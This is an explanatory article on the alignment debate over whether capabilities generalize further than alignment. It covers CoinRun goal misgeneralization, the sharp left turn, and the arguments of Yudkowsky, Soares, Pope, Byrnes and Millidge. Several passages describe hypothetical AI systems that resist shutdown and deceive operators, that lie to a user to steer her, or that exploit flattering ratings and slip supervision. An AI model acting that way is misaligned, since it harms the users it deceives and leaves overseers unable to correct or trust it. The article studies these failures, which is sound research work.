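# Whether alignment or capabilities generalize further as AI systems become more capable

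## What is being compared

Developers train an AI system on one set of situations and then use it in others. Generalization is the degree to which what the system learned holds up in those new situations. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, have long disagreed about whether capabilities or alignment generalizes further as systems become more capable. A system's capabilities are what it can do, including how well it predicts, plans and brings about results. Its alignment is the degree to which its goals and conduct are those its developers intended.

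If capabilities generalize further than alignment, a system could pass every safety test its developers can run and still do great harm once it became able to act in ways the tests never covered. If alignment generalizes further, good conduct in weaker systems is decent evidence about stronger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argued in 2022 that capabilities generalize further. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that values are easier to learn than dangerous skills, and Beren Millidge concluded in 2024 that alignment generalizes further. These writers sometimes use the same words to mean different things, and part of their dispute disappears once those meanings are separated.

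### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous amount of text and compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. If the network gave probability p to the fragment that really came next, the loss is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts, some reasoning and a fair picture of how people think, so a pretrained model acquires a good deal of each.

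A language model that has only been pretrained does not yet act as an assistant. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the response of GPT-3, an early pretrained model from OpenAI, to a question about how to steal from a grocery store. The model continued with similar questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car, which is a sensible way to continue the text.

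To get from there to an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score outputs as the people would. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this setting, researchers call the language model the policy, meaning the part of the system that chooses outputs or actions. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which don't require a reward model, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

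Capabilities and alignment therefore end up in the same parameters, and often come from the same training runs. Training doesn't directly constrain how a system behaves in situations it leaves out. Shah and colleagues formalize this by considering two settings of the parameters that score equally well on the training data but behave differently on later data. Because the scores are equal, which setting training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. The difference may appear only under distribution shift, a change between the situations seen in training and those met later.

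### The sharp left turn

The question in its present form comes from two texts from 2022. One is Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 21, Yudkowsky claims that capabilities will generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far. The claim is about what happens after that point, and a system that has not reached it may look fine.

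Soares devoted a post, *A central AI alignment problem*, to the same claim. Soares expects that some team will eventually have a system that generalizes so far beyond its training that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. Soares calls this point the sharp left turn, and expects the system's alignment to prove shallow at the same moment. The post illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives stated in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly, so the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the training that made the systems reason accurately about bad situations still works, but the training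 that made them accept being shut down fails.

Soares says that the term "sharp left turn" refers to "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Readers often took it to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent, but Soares treats that as only one possible route. Humans outstripped the other animals without understanding or controlling how their own brains work. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Sharp left turn discourse*, defines the turn more exactly as the start of open-ended autonomous learning, in which a system gains new knowledge by producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them, without new data from people. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in that time. On this account, the turn differs from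 both adding computing power and having AI do AI research, and it need not happen overnight.

In a follow-up post, Soares makes two predictions about the sharp left turn. The weaker is that alignment will not generalize as well as capabilities do. The stronger, which someone could doubt while accepting the weaker, is that the turn will break alignment properties the system already had.

### CoinRun

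In a small experiment from before the debate, a skill carried over and a goal did not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points of reward, and nothing else earns any. The agent was a neural network that receives the pixels on the screen and picks the next move. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, and in all of them the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place and let the agent play with no further training.

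The agent still got past enemies and obstacles competently. It generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports exact figures from a repeat of the training. Across 50,000 of the changed levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13%, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between three rightward moves. Anyone heading right will reach many coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong's company was promoting its own remedy, and a poor result from the standard agent helped its case, but the behaviour matches what Langosco and colleagues had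 already seen.

The skill survived because the obstacles and enemies differed from level to level, so memorized moves would not have been enough and training rewarded a general ability to get past them. The intended goal did not survive because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and reaching that end earned exactly the same reward in every training level, and no amount of further training on such levels could have distinguished the two goals. On the test levels, where the two goals differed, the agent behaved as if it were maximizing a reward for reaching the right-hand end. The reward had been specified correctly, but both goals fitted it equally well during training, and the agent learned the one that Langosco and colleagues suggest is easier to learn.

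This is usually called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays skilled in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A small change to training can prevent much of it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. One reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the post that presented the experiment, noted that this cut the goal failures to about a third. A similar change was less effective in a maze game, where the agent had learned to run to the upper right corner because a piece of cheese always lay there. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Both remedies also depend on knowing which feature to vary. Shah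 and colleagues regard this as the core difficulty, since a great many features of the world stay fixed throughout training and nobody has a list of them.

A system can also fail in a new situation because the skill itself breaks. Slides by Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the picture's contrast, which corrupts what the CoinRun agent sees. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training, it learned to do this by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and kept following that partner, incurring repeated penalties even though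 it could observe its past reward. An agent that idles or moves at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1, while the competent follower scored well below zero. Safety researchers worry more about skilled pursuit of the wrong goal than about loss of skill because it can do more harm in this way.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

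Shah and colleagues also define capabilities more loosely than goals. They count a system as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning there would make it do the task well, but as having a goal only if it pursues that goal with no tuning. A system that needs a small correction in a new setting therefore counts as having kept its capability and lost its goal. This is a reasonable way to describe the danger, because a deployed system acts before anyone has corrected it, but it favours capabilities when used to measure which of the two generalizes further.

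### Three meanings of "alignment generalizes"

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which has no concept of what anyone wants, a language model has processed a vast amount of writing on the subject. For a language model, "alignment generalizes" can mean any of three things.

"Alignment generalizes" can mean that the system still understands what people want when the situation is unfamiliar. One can test this by asking the system, and the two sides disagree about it less than they seem to. Soares supposed in 2022 that a model could learn to answer moral questions as well as any others, and held that this was "not much evidence either way" about the difficulty of alignment. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the company Goodfire AI, restates the pessimistic case and says that the main obstacle is not AI systems being confused about what their supervisors want.

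Alignment generalizing can mean that a system's judgement of outcomes stays accurate. This requires more than knowing what people want in general, since a system may be able to describe that and still misjudge a particular result. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers correctly may go wrong on strange ones. The CoinRun agent is a small example. Its network has an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

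Alignment generalizing can also mean that the intended goal still governs what the system does. Good judgement in one part of the system does not guarantee this. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, passing the spot that the critic rated highest. RLHF similarly separates judging from acting, since the reward model scores outputs during training but the policy acts afterwards.

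Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that understands what its user wants but acts against it. The assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when this mostly means booking restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant knows she prefers one but still urges her to go to a restaurant, and when she says she would rather not get sick, it tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. More knowledge of Alice would not help, because the assistant already has the relevant knowledge and uses it to persuade her.

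### Two meanings of "further"

"Further" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a property holds in a wider range of situations, including ones very unlike those in training, or that it takes less training to reach the same result. In CoinRun, the two senses lead to opposite conclusions. When the coin was always at the right in training, the agent's skill held over a wider range of levels than its goal did, so the capability generalized further in the first sense. But placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, was enough to repair much of the goal, whereas the agent needed the whole training run to learn to get through a level. By that measure, the goal generalized further.

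A writer can thus be right on one reading of the question and wrong on another. It may be true that language models grasp human values early and with little effort, but that claim is about what models understand and how easily they learn it. Soares's claim is about how systems behave and across what range of situations, and it covers only systems past the sharp left turn. Neither claim refutes the other. In Byrnes's one-sentence summaries of the two positions, the optimist says that if an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, that motivation can guide it in a wide variety of situations. The pessimist asks whether the motivation is robust, given how drastically autonomous learning will change the system's ideas and options. The pessimist can accept the optimist's conditional and still doubt that an AI's motivation will ever be that robust.

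Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, made the first attempt to set the arguments side by side. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not explained their reasons in much detail, so in a 2022 post he listed nine arguments for the MIRI claim and seven against it, after what he described as a few hours' effort. The arguments do not all address the same reading of the claim, so one for it and one against it can both be correct. For example, the CoinRun result, which Kumar listed as weak support for the claim, concerns conduct over a range of situations. One of the opposing arguments concerns cost. It holds that alignment adds little to the cost of a capable system because it only has to point the system at knowledge it already has. Kumar cited GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to adapt to summarizing text.

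## The case that capabilities generalize further

Most arguments that capabilities generalize further build on a difference between false beliefs and wrong goals. A false belief will eventually lead a system to make a prediction that fails, but a system can pursue the wrong goal without failing at anything, except by the standards of the people who wanted it to have a different goal.

### Feedback from the world

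Yudkowsky argues that training corrects mistaken beliefs more reliably than mistaken goals. Questions about what the world is like or what an action will cause have something close to a single set of right answers. When a system gets them wrong, "reality hits back": its predictions fail, the loss goes up, and training changes whatever produced the mistake. The change often improves other predictions too, because a flaw in reasoning that spoils predictions about economics will probably spoil predictions about chemistry. Goals have no single set of right answers, and training doesn't correct a goal that matches the intended one in every training case, even if the two diverge widely elsewhere. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to go to the right-hand wall instead of the coin.

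Defenders of this argument sometimes use the example of an AI that is meant to play Atari games well and to want as much diamond in the universe as possible. Suppose it instead comes to want to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. It will then act in training just as the intended system would. Practicing one Atari game will probably make it better at others, but more practice won't make it care about diamonds.

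One reply on Kumar's list is that developers train models on preferences as well as facts, so training corrects a bad answer to a moral question just as it corrects a bad prediction. Developers also put a great deal of work into examples of safe behaviour, and more capable models can help them produce more. The corrections may become finer as the model improves. A model that has learned never to lie, but not that one may lie to Nazis to protect someone, will be penalised when it gets that case wrong. On this view, a model that has acquired half of human values does come under pressure to acquire the rest.

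Proponents reply that these corrections come from raters, who approve of some things they would not want if they understood them better. Yudkowsky adds that raters' mistakes are regular, so a learner that predicts ratings as well as possible will predict the mistakes too, and will give high scores to answers that exploit them. Developers can try to repair the ratings, but they rely on the same fallible judgement to notice that something is wrong. They also cannot collect ratings for the cases that matter most, since they cannot let a system try to kill its operators in order to give it a low rating if it succeeds. The raters' supervision may not carry over to those cases, even though the laws of physics still apply there.

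One reader of Kumar's list objected that this sets too high a standard for ratings. Training uses ratings to strengthen some habits and weaken others, so they don't have to be safe for a system to maximize. If an assistant says that it hates dogs and then denies having said so, marking down the denial makes similar lies less likely, without necessarily giving the assistant the goal of getting high marks. The same reader conceded that the assistant might learn something other than honesty, such as a rule to be honest wherever a human would have lied. A system could therefore avoid learning a bad goal despite flawed ratings, or fail to learn the intended one even if the ratings are good. Yudkowsky's argument is much more persuasive for situations that raters can't reach or judge than for ordinary ones, where they can keep correcting the model.

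### The free parameter

Soares explains the same asymmetry by arguing that many different kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, much as counting apples and counting coins both teach arithmetic. He compares general capability to an attractor well, a low point that systems roll into from many starting points. The well has "a free parameter", which is what the system uses its capabilities for, so systems with opposite aims can fall into the same well. Soares sees no comparable well that draws a system's aims towards those of its developers. Kumar's list includes a similar argument based on simplicity. If the principles of intelligence are simpler to specify than those of doing what people want, a training process that favours simple solutions will find intelligence first.

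If a system's goals are a free parameter, that would explain why alignment doesn't improve by itself. Soares also argues that growing capabilities damage the alignment a system already has, using a fictional company, OpenMind, as an example. Its systems' training in accurate reasoning survives the sharp left turn because accurate beliefs help with almost any objective. Their training to accept removal fails because being switched off would stop them from pursuing almost any objective. A weak system may accept removal out of trained habit, but a system that plans well will recognize removal as an obstacle. If its operators would shut it down on learning what it intends, it also has a reason to deceive them. The ban on strip-mining in Minecraft has the same weakness, because extra resources are useful for most purposes.

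Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility, a system's willingness to be corrected or shut down, to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems, but it contradicts everything else the system knows about addition, and new problems will expose the contradiction. OpenMind's success with moral questions doesn't help either, because a system can keep answering them correctly whatever it is trying to achieve. Soares notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to conclude that making chimpanzees much more intelligent would make them any more likely to give up their hunger for the sake of reproductive fitness.

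Yudkowsky's test for real success is to have an AI put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great capability. Doing this task rather than another shows that the developers can direct the system, and stopping afterwards shows that it stays within limits. OpenMind had seen systems follow directions and stay within limits only when those systems were too weak to copy a strawberry.

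OpenMind is an illustration, not evidence, and Soares says he is summarizing his position rather than arguing for it. There are at least three objections to that position. One comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who points out that most directions you can fire a gun in miss the target, but this tells you little about whether someone who is aiming will hit it. Developers can likewise try to set a free parameter. Pessimists accept this but answer that current training aims badly, so the dispute is again about the quality of feedback.

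Another response is to deny that capable systems must pursue a goal in the required sense. Kumar's list includes the point that people care about many things and mostly don't try to push the whole world towards one simple objective. A system that simulates physics or designs chips may be very useful without having any plan that switching it off would disrupt. This response weakens the argument more when applied to narrow tools than to agents that developers build to carry out long tasks despite obstacles.

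Corrigibility might also have an attractor of its own. A system that mostly wants its operators to be able to correct it has a reason to help them find the ways in which it doesn't want this. Some people at MIRI think this is plausible, although they expect that getting a system close enough to corrigibility for this to work would take far more care than developers now show. If they are right, Soares's claim that there is no alignment well is too strong.

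Soares's account is hard to test before a sharp left turn happens. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them. He acknowledges that it is inconvenient that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late.

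### Errors of skill and errors of value

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies how neural networks work internally, published *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* on 19 August 2026. It is the most concrete version of the pessimistic case, and its argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in capability or on recursive self-improvement.

The first argument is that general skill lowers almost any loss. A training environment is never quite what its designers think it is, because it contains wrong labels, bugs and strategies that nobody foresaw. Capabilities survive this because a model that reasons its way around an unforeseen complication has still practised reasoning. If engineers accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it would recite the weather badly but would still gain knowledge. Even cheating on tests may require a model to use skill and persistence.

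Alignment has no such tolerance for mistakes, according to Bushnaq, and training may select against it. A model with humanlike empathy might spend some of its effort wondering whether it should keep solving calculus problems. A less humanlike model without this distraction would score slightly better, so training would favour it. Raters may likewise reward agreeableness over sincerity. In both cases, the developers have selected for the wrong thing before the model meets any unfamiliar situation. How much this matters depends on the size of the difference in score and on whether training can find the less humanlike model. The post measures neither.

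The second argument concerns what happens after training, and relies on two hypothetical flaws. In the first, a model has learned from accidental patterns in its training data that answers to problems with logarithms almost always begin with the digit 2. The model can also calculate logarithms, since it has to get the other digits right. Later it uses a wrong answer in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The code fails, the bridge behaves absurdly, or the number contradicts other information the model has. Because the model's goal is a working simulation, it looks for the error, traces it to the logarithm, and recalculates without the learned bias, all without supervision.

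Suppose developers try to teach a model to value being nice, but raters sometimes give better marks to flattery. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem nice and also to make people psychologically dependent on it. If it later notices the second desire, it will have no failed program or collapsing bridge to show that the desire is a mistake. It might drop that desire, but it might equally drop the niceness or blend the two into a new trait. Because it will judge its desires by the ones it already has, reflection can make them more consistent without bringing them closer to what the developers wanted.

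Someone might reply that the model could also want to have whatever values its trainers intended. It would then treat the wish for dependence as a defect, as it did the logarithm habit, and could ask the trainers about doubtful cases. Bushnaq answers that somebody has to put this desire into the model too, and cleanly enough that it wins when it conflicts with the others. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects the model to correct its values without being given a desire to do so, but it leaves open how hard instilling that desire is. A single desire to be corrected may be much easier to instil than a complete and accurate set of human values. If it takes hold, errors in the model's values can become self-correcting too, which is the same possibility as the corrigibility attractor.

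The contrast also depends on the kind of skill. The logarithm error was discovered because a bridge simulation gives a clear and quick result. A mistaken theory of military strategy or moral philosophy may go uncorrected for a long time because feedback in those fields is slower and less clear. Trainers can also correct the wish for dependence while they are still supervising the model, so Bushnaq's argument applies fully only once supervision has ended or the model has found a way around it.

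### Human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares treat human evolution as the one real case in which capabilities have already generalized further than alignment. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. It produced creatures who like food and sex, which served that end well enough when nobody could reason about genes. People later came to understand fitness and could in principle have made it their aim, but they invented condoms instead. Their capabilities extended as far as landing on the Moon, without any special selection for rocket engineers, while the "goal" of fitness never took over their motives. Bushnaq adds that people do work around inherited reactions that hinder them. For example, they try to stay calm in a mathematics exam, where the adrenaline that once helped against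 tigers does harm, but they feel no similar urge to fix their fondness for sex without children.

Yudkowsky also argues that humans diverged from fitness suddenly, rather than at a steady rate that an observer could have measured and corrected. Contraception and much else arrived in a single burst, late in the growth of human capabilities, and at about the same time broke many of the links between what humans pursued and their reproductive fitness.

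In a 2023 post, Pope replied that the burst had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Brains learn throughout life, but before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Only genes carried information forward, and selection adjusts them once per generation. Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Once people could teach their children, they passed on some of what they had learned. Even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

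Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable wasted learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into a single large training run that adjusts the model's parameters directly, and they don't delete billions of steps of learning after each small design change. Researchers have tried training methods with one learning process inside another. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, but researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

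Pope's separate objection about goals is that comparing ancient and modern people means comparing two training runs on different data, because each brain starts afresh and learns from the world it grows up in. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, kept the same parameters when it moved from its training levels to new ones. Pope adds that the brain's reward circuitry never referred to fitness, whereas developers can train a model directly on examples of what they want. To repeat evolution's result, he says, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

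Yudkowsky had replied to this kind of objection in advance, arguing that evolution is our only example of an outer process producing a general intelligence. But one example is weak evidence about a new case once we know what caused the outcome and that cause is absent from the new case. Pope's calculation is a good reason not to predict the speed of AI progress from human prehistory. It is a weaker answer to Soares's claim about goals, which doesn't depend on a factor of a billion.

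### Byrnes's "Ev"

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and in *Sharp left turn discourse* he replaces it with a story. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns during life, along with innate drives to steer it, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa at that time and adjusts it until people behave as she hoped, then leaves and returns in 2025.

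In the analogy, Ev represents AI programmers, the innate drives represent the reward they choose, and a human lifetime of learning represents AI training. Most of Pope's objection no longer applies, because the analogy no longer involves evolution. Ev's tests gave good results, although nobody in them wanted fitness for its own sake or had even heard of it. When she returns, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video games instead of the landscape, and taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. Most of the drives still work as she designed them, but people are acting on them in a world she never tested.

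Autonomous learning changed that world, as people generated, selected and accumulated ideas. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, could improve without human examples because it had exact rules for who had won, and a proof checker can give an AI the same certainty in formal mathematics. Human mathematicians built their subject without proof checkers, relying on trained judgment about which ideas make sense. Byrnes calls this discernment, and stresses that it works in any field and improves with use.

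Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture covers how people generate and transmit ideas but neglects how they select and accumulate them. Pope thinks language models already have the human advantage in transmission, so he expects no second leap from it. He also expects an AI's progress in a new field to stall unless it gathers new data there. Byrnes replies that some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and that many useful results in published papers go unnoticed, so an AI with good discernment could go well beyond human knowledge before it had run many experiments.

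Autonomous learning matters for alignment because the learner causes its own distribution shift. Each discovery gives it options that no one had in mind during training. The method of discovery keeps working, since testing ideas against the world worked for seventeenth-century physics and still works for modern biotechnology. There is no equivalent test of whether old motives still produce the behavior their designer intended. Byrnes thus makes Yudkowsky's point about feedback, but adds a reason to expect that a system will leave the range of situations in which its developers tested it.

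Several writers dispute that Ev should be disappointed. Kaj Sotala points out that people still like sweet tastes and sex, as Ev designed them to. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that humans have not abandoned fitness. As Byrnes summarizes their case, people still have children, have not gone extinct and may yet settle other planets. Byrnes answers that whether Ev would welcome the outcome depends on which goals we give her. She might not mind if people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, or she might think it destroyed everything she had worked for. He relies only on the claim that she would be surprised. This is a weaker claim than misalignment, and predicting catastrophe from it requires a further argument that the surprises would be bad.

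Programmers also have advantages that Ev lacked. They can look inside a model, test it in simulations, and try to make it explicitly want the intended goal, whereas Ev never got humans to want fitness explicitly. Byrnes doubts that testing in advance can give much confidence, since he has watched people all his life and still can't say what humanity will be like in the far future. He takes supervision more seriously, because Ev was away for 100,000 years and programmers don't have to be. If people review each new discovery and say what they want done with it, the analogy is much weaker.

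Byrnes expects that people will eventually build systems that learn without such close review, because those systems will be able to do much more. Pope's third condition, an inner learner that runs without supervision, would then hold. His first condition, that the objective leaves out human values, depends on how well developers can instil a goal directly. The human case can't settle that, since neither evolution nor Ev instilled a goal directly. But it does show that creatures can behave as their designer wants throughout testing without sharing the designer's goal, and that their own inventions can later make their behaviour diverge from that goal.

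## The case that alignment generalizes further

Millidge wrote his 2024 post after reading an aside in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a recipe for RLHF that open-source developers could afford. Fresh human judgements cost too much, so Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on existing collections of preferences and used it to label new answers from the policy. Earlier work had shown that training on such labels improves policies. In the aside, they conjectured that this happens because a reward model "usually generalizes better than the policy".

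Millidge came to think that judging outcomes is probably easy, so the ability to judge them should hold over a wider range of situations than the ability to bring them about. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes gives the example that he is already against making a super-plague, even though he doesn't know how to make one. If a reward model's judgement stands for alignment and a policy's skill for capabilities, Millidge's conclusion is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claimed.

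The aside is weak evidence by itself, since Dong and colleagues didn't test it. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), suggests that the range of possible reward functions may be less complex than the range of possible policies, which would make a good reward function easier to learn than a good policy. This is also only a suspicion, and the paper still rates a reward model's labels below new human ones. In both papers, "generalizes" refers to new answers to fairly ordinary requests, whereas Soares's claim is about systems with options that no rater has considered.

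### The size of a reward model

Millidge's first argument is that reward models are often small additions to a large network. When a language model processes a request and an answer, it produces an internal state h, a list of numbers that encodes the text. Normally the last layer turns h into probabilities for the next fragment. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that computes a single score:

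r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. In the eight-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues used, h has 4,096 numbers, so the added part has only 4,097 parameters.

Training uses the pairs of answers that people have compared. The standard assumption is that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the difference between the two scores. Training therefore minimizes

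−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Only the difference between the scores matters, so b cancels out and only the 4,096 weights affect the loss.

If such a small part can pick out what people prefer, the network must already represent something close to it. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* supports this by reading judgements about human wellbeing from a language model's internal representations, without any training on preferences. The accuracy was comparable to the 74.6% that an older model reached after training on a whole dataset of such judgements. Millidge's view that an understanding of values comes "mostly for free" with pretraining looks right, at least for ordinary cases.

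The new layer's small size doesn't show that judging is easier than acting. Its 4,097 parameters are useless without the billions beneath them, and Dong and colleagues trained the whole network along with the new layer. The choice of pretrained network also has a lasting effect on which answers a reward model prefers, even when researchers vary the preference data. Small additions can change policies too. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, developers freeze a network and train thin matrices alongside its large ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest such addition has 8,192 parameters. If a policy or reward model learns a new task through a small addition, the network probably already contained most of what the task required, but the task may still be hard.

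Comparisons of judges and policies of different sizes give mixed evidence. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters raised an eight-billion-parameter policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, from 23.7 to 50.2. A judge can therefore help even when it is much smaller than the policy. But this reward model had its own pretraining stage, which weakens Millidge's point that reward models work well without serious effort. A larger version raised the score to 72.3. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that enlarging the judge kept helping even when it was already bigger than the policy, although this doesn't establish that judging is the harder job.

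The simple scoring layer may also generalize less well than a judge that writes out its verdict. *GRAM* (2025) found that reward models with such a layer did better on test data similar to their training data, while models that generate their verdict as text did better on unfamiliar data. The ease of adding a scoring layer is therefore weak evidence of how far its judgements can be trusted.

### Caution

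Millidge also argues that uncertainty about value has a simple remedy. A system that can't tell whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no comparable remedy, because an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar never learns to act well. Millidge grants that such caution is often not the best policy for an agent that has to explore, but he thinks it makes sense for a very capable AI, since nobody wants one to explore far in the space of values.

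Developers could put this into practice by training several reward models and using the lowest score. An answer with scores of 9, 9 and 1 would get 1. But if all the reward models have learned from raters to favor flattery, a flattering answer may score 9 on all of them. Caution helps when a system can recognize that it might be wrong, but the system may be confident when it makes its worst errors. Caution also requires a safe fallback. A chatbot can stop and ask, but a system running a power grid may do harm by stopping.

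Joe Carlsmith makes a related case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that alien or flawed motives are a serious problem in a system that optimizes extremely hard for long-term aims, but that developers don't need to build such systems. A system that follows instructions in safe ways can tolerate more error in its values. Carlsmith finds this most reassuring for systems of intermediate capability. If he is right, alignment has to meet a lower standard, but developers still have to instil the disposition to follow instructions safely.

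### Judging and producing

Millidge's third argument comes from the theory of computation, where checking a solution often seems far easier than finding one. A computer can check a 20-step formal proof by going through each step. If there are ten options at each step, a blind search for the proof may have to consider 10^20 candidates. Theorists haven't proved that a gap of this kind must exist for every method of search, but most believe it. Millidge thinks that alignment corresponds, to some extent, to checking and capabilities to finding.

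The correspondence is doubtful because a plan, unlike a proof, does not contain everything a checker needs. Suppose an AI produces a million lines of code that will supposedly yield a cure for cancer and do no harm when run. Nobody can judge this plan without predicting what the code will do. Millidge's argument is stronger when someone has already described a situation in full and the only question left is whether it would be good. A hostile planner also has an advantage familiar from computer security, since it needs only one serious flaw that the judge will miss, while the judge must rule out all of them before approving the plan as safe.

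A defender of Millidge's argument pointed out that bosses check their workers' output, and that people choose decent air conditioners without being able to build one. But bosses and buyers mostly judge products that already exist, and they can complain later if something goes wrong. Developers could also demand a machine-checkable proof that a plan is safe. That would restore the checker's advantage, but only for kinds of safety that someone can state formally.

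Judging a plan may still be easier than devising it, since predicting the effects of one plan is usually less work than searching through many. A system's judgement of plans can therefore generalize further than its ability to make them. But predicting a plan's effects is also a capability, and the system's judgement can't generalize further than that capability does.

### Human judgement

Millidge's last two arguments concern people. He holds that almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. One critic objected that people disagree wildly about whether a given president was great. The reply was that "mistake" here means a mistake by the person's own values. This answers the example but makes the claim hard to test, because a person's judgments are also the main evidence of their values.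 And if people often don't know what they want, it is harder to decide what goals to give a machine. Millidge treats that problem as a separate part of alignment.

He also observes that young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they can bring it about. This suggests that evaluation can develop before skill, but not that a learner will adopt the evaluations its teachers intend. A toddler's desire for a biscuit is the child's own, whereas an aligned AI must act on the values of its developers or users.

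### Errors that a policy can find

Millidge doesn't think anyone has settled which values to give an AI, and he admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly from planning and partly from trained habit. He also accepts that a reward model that generalizes well may still have errors that a policy can find, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model and nothing restrains it.

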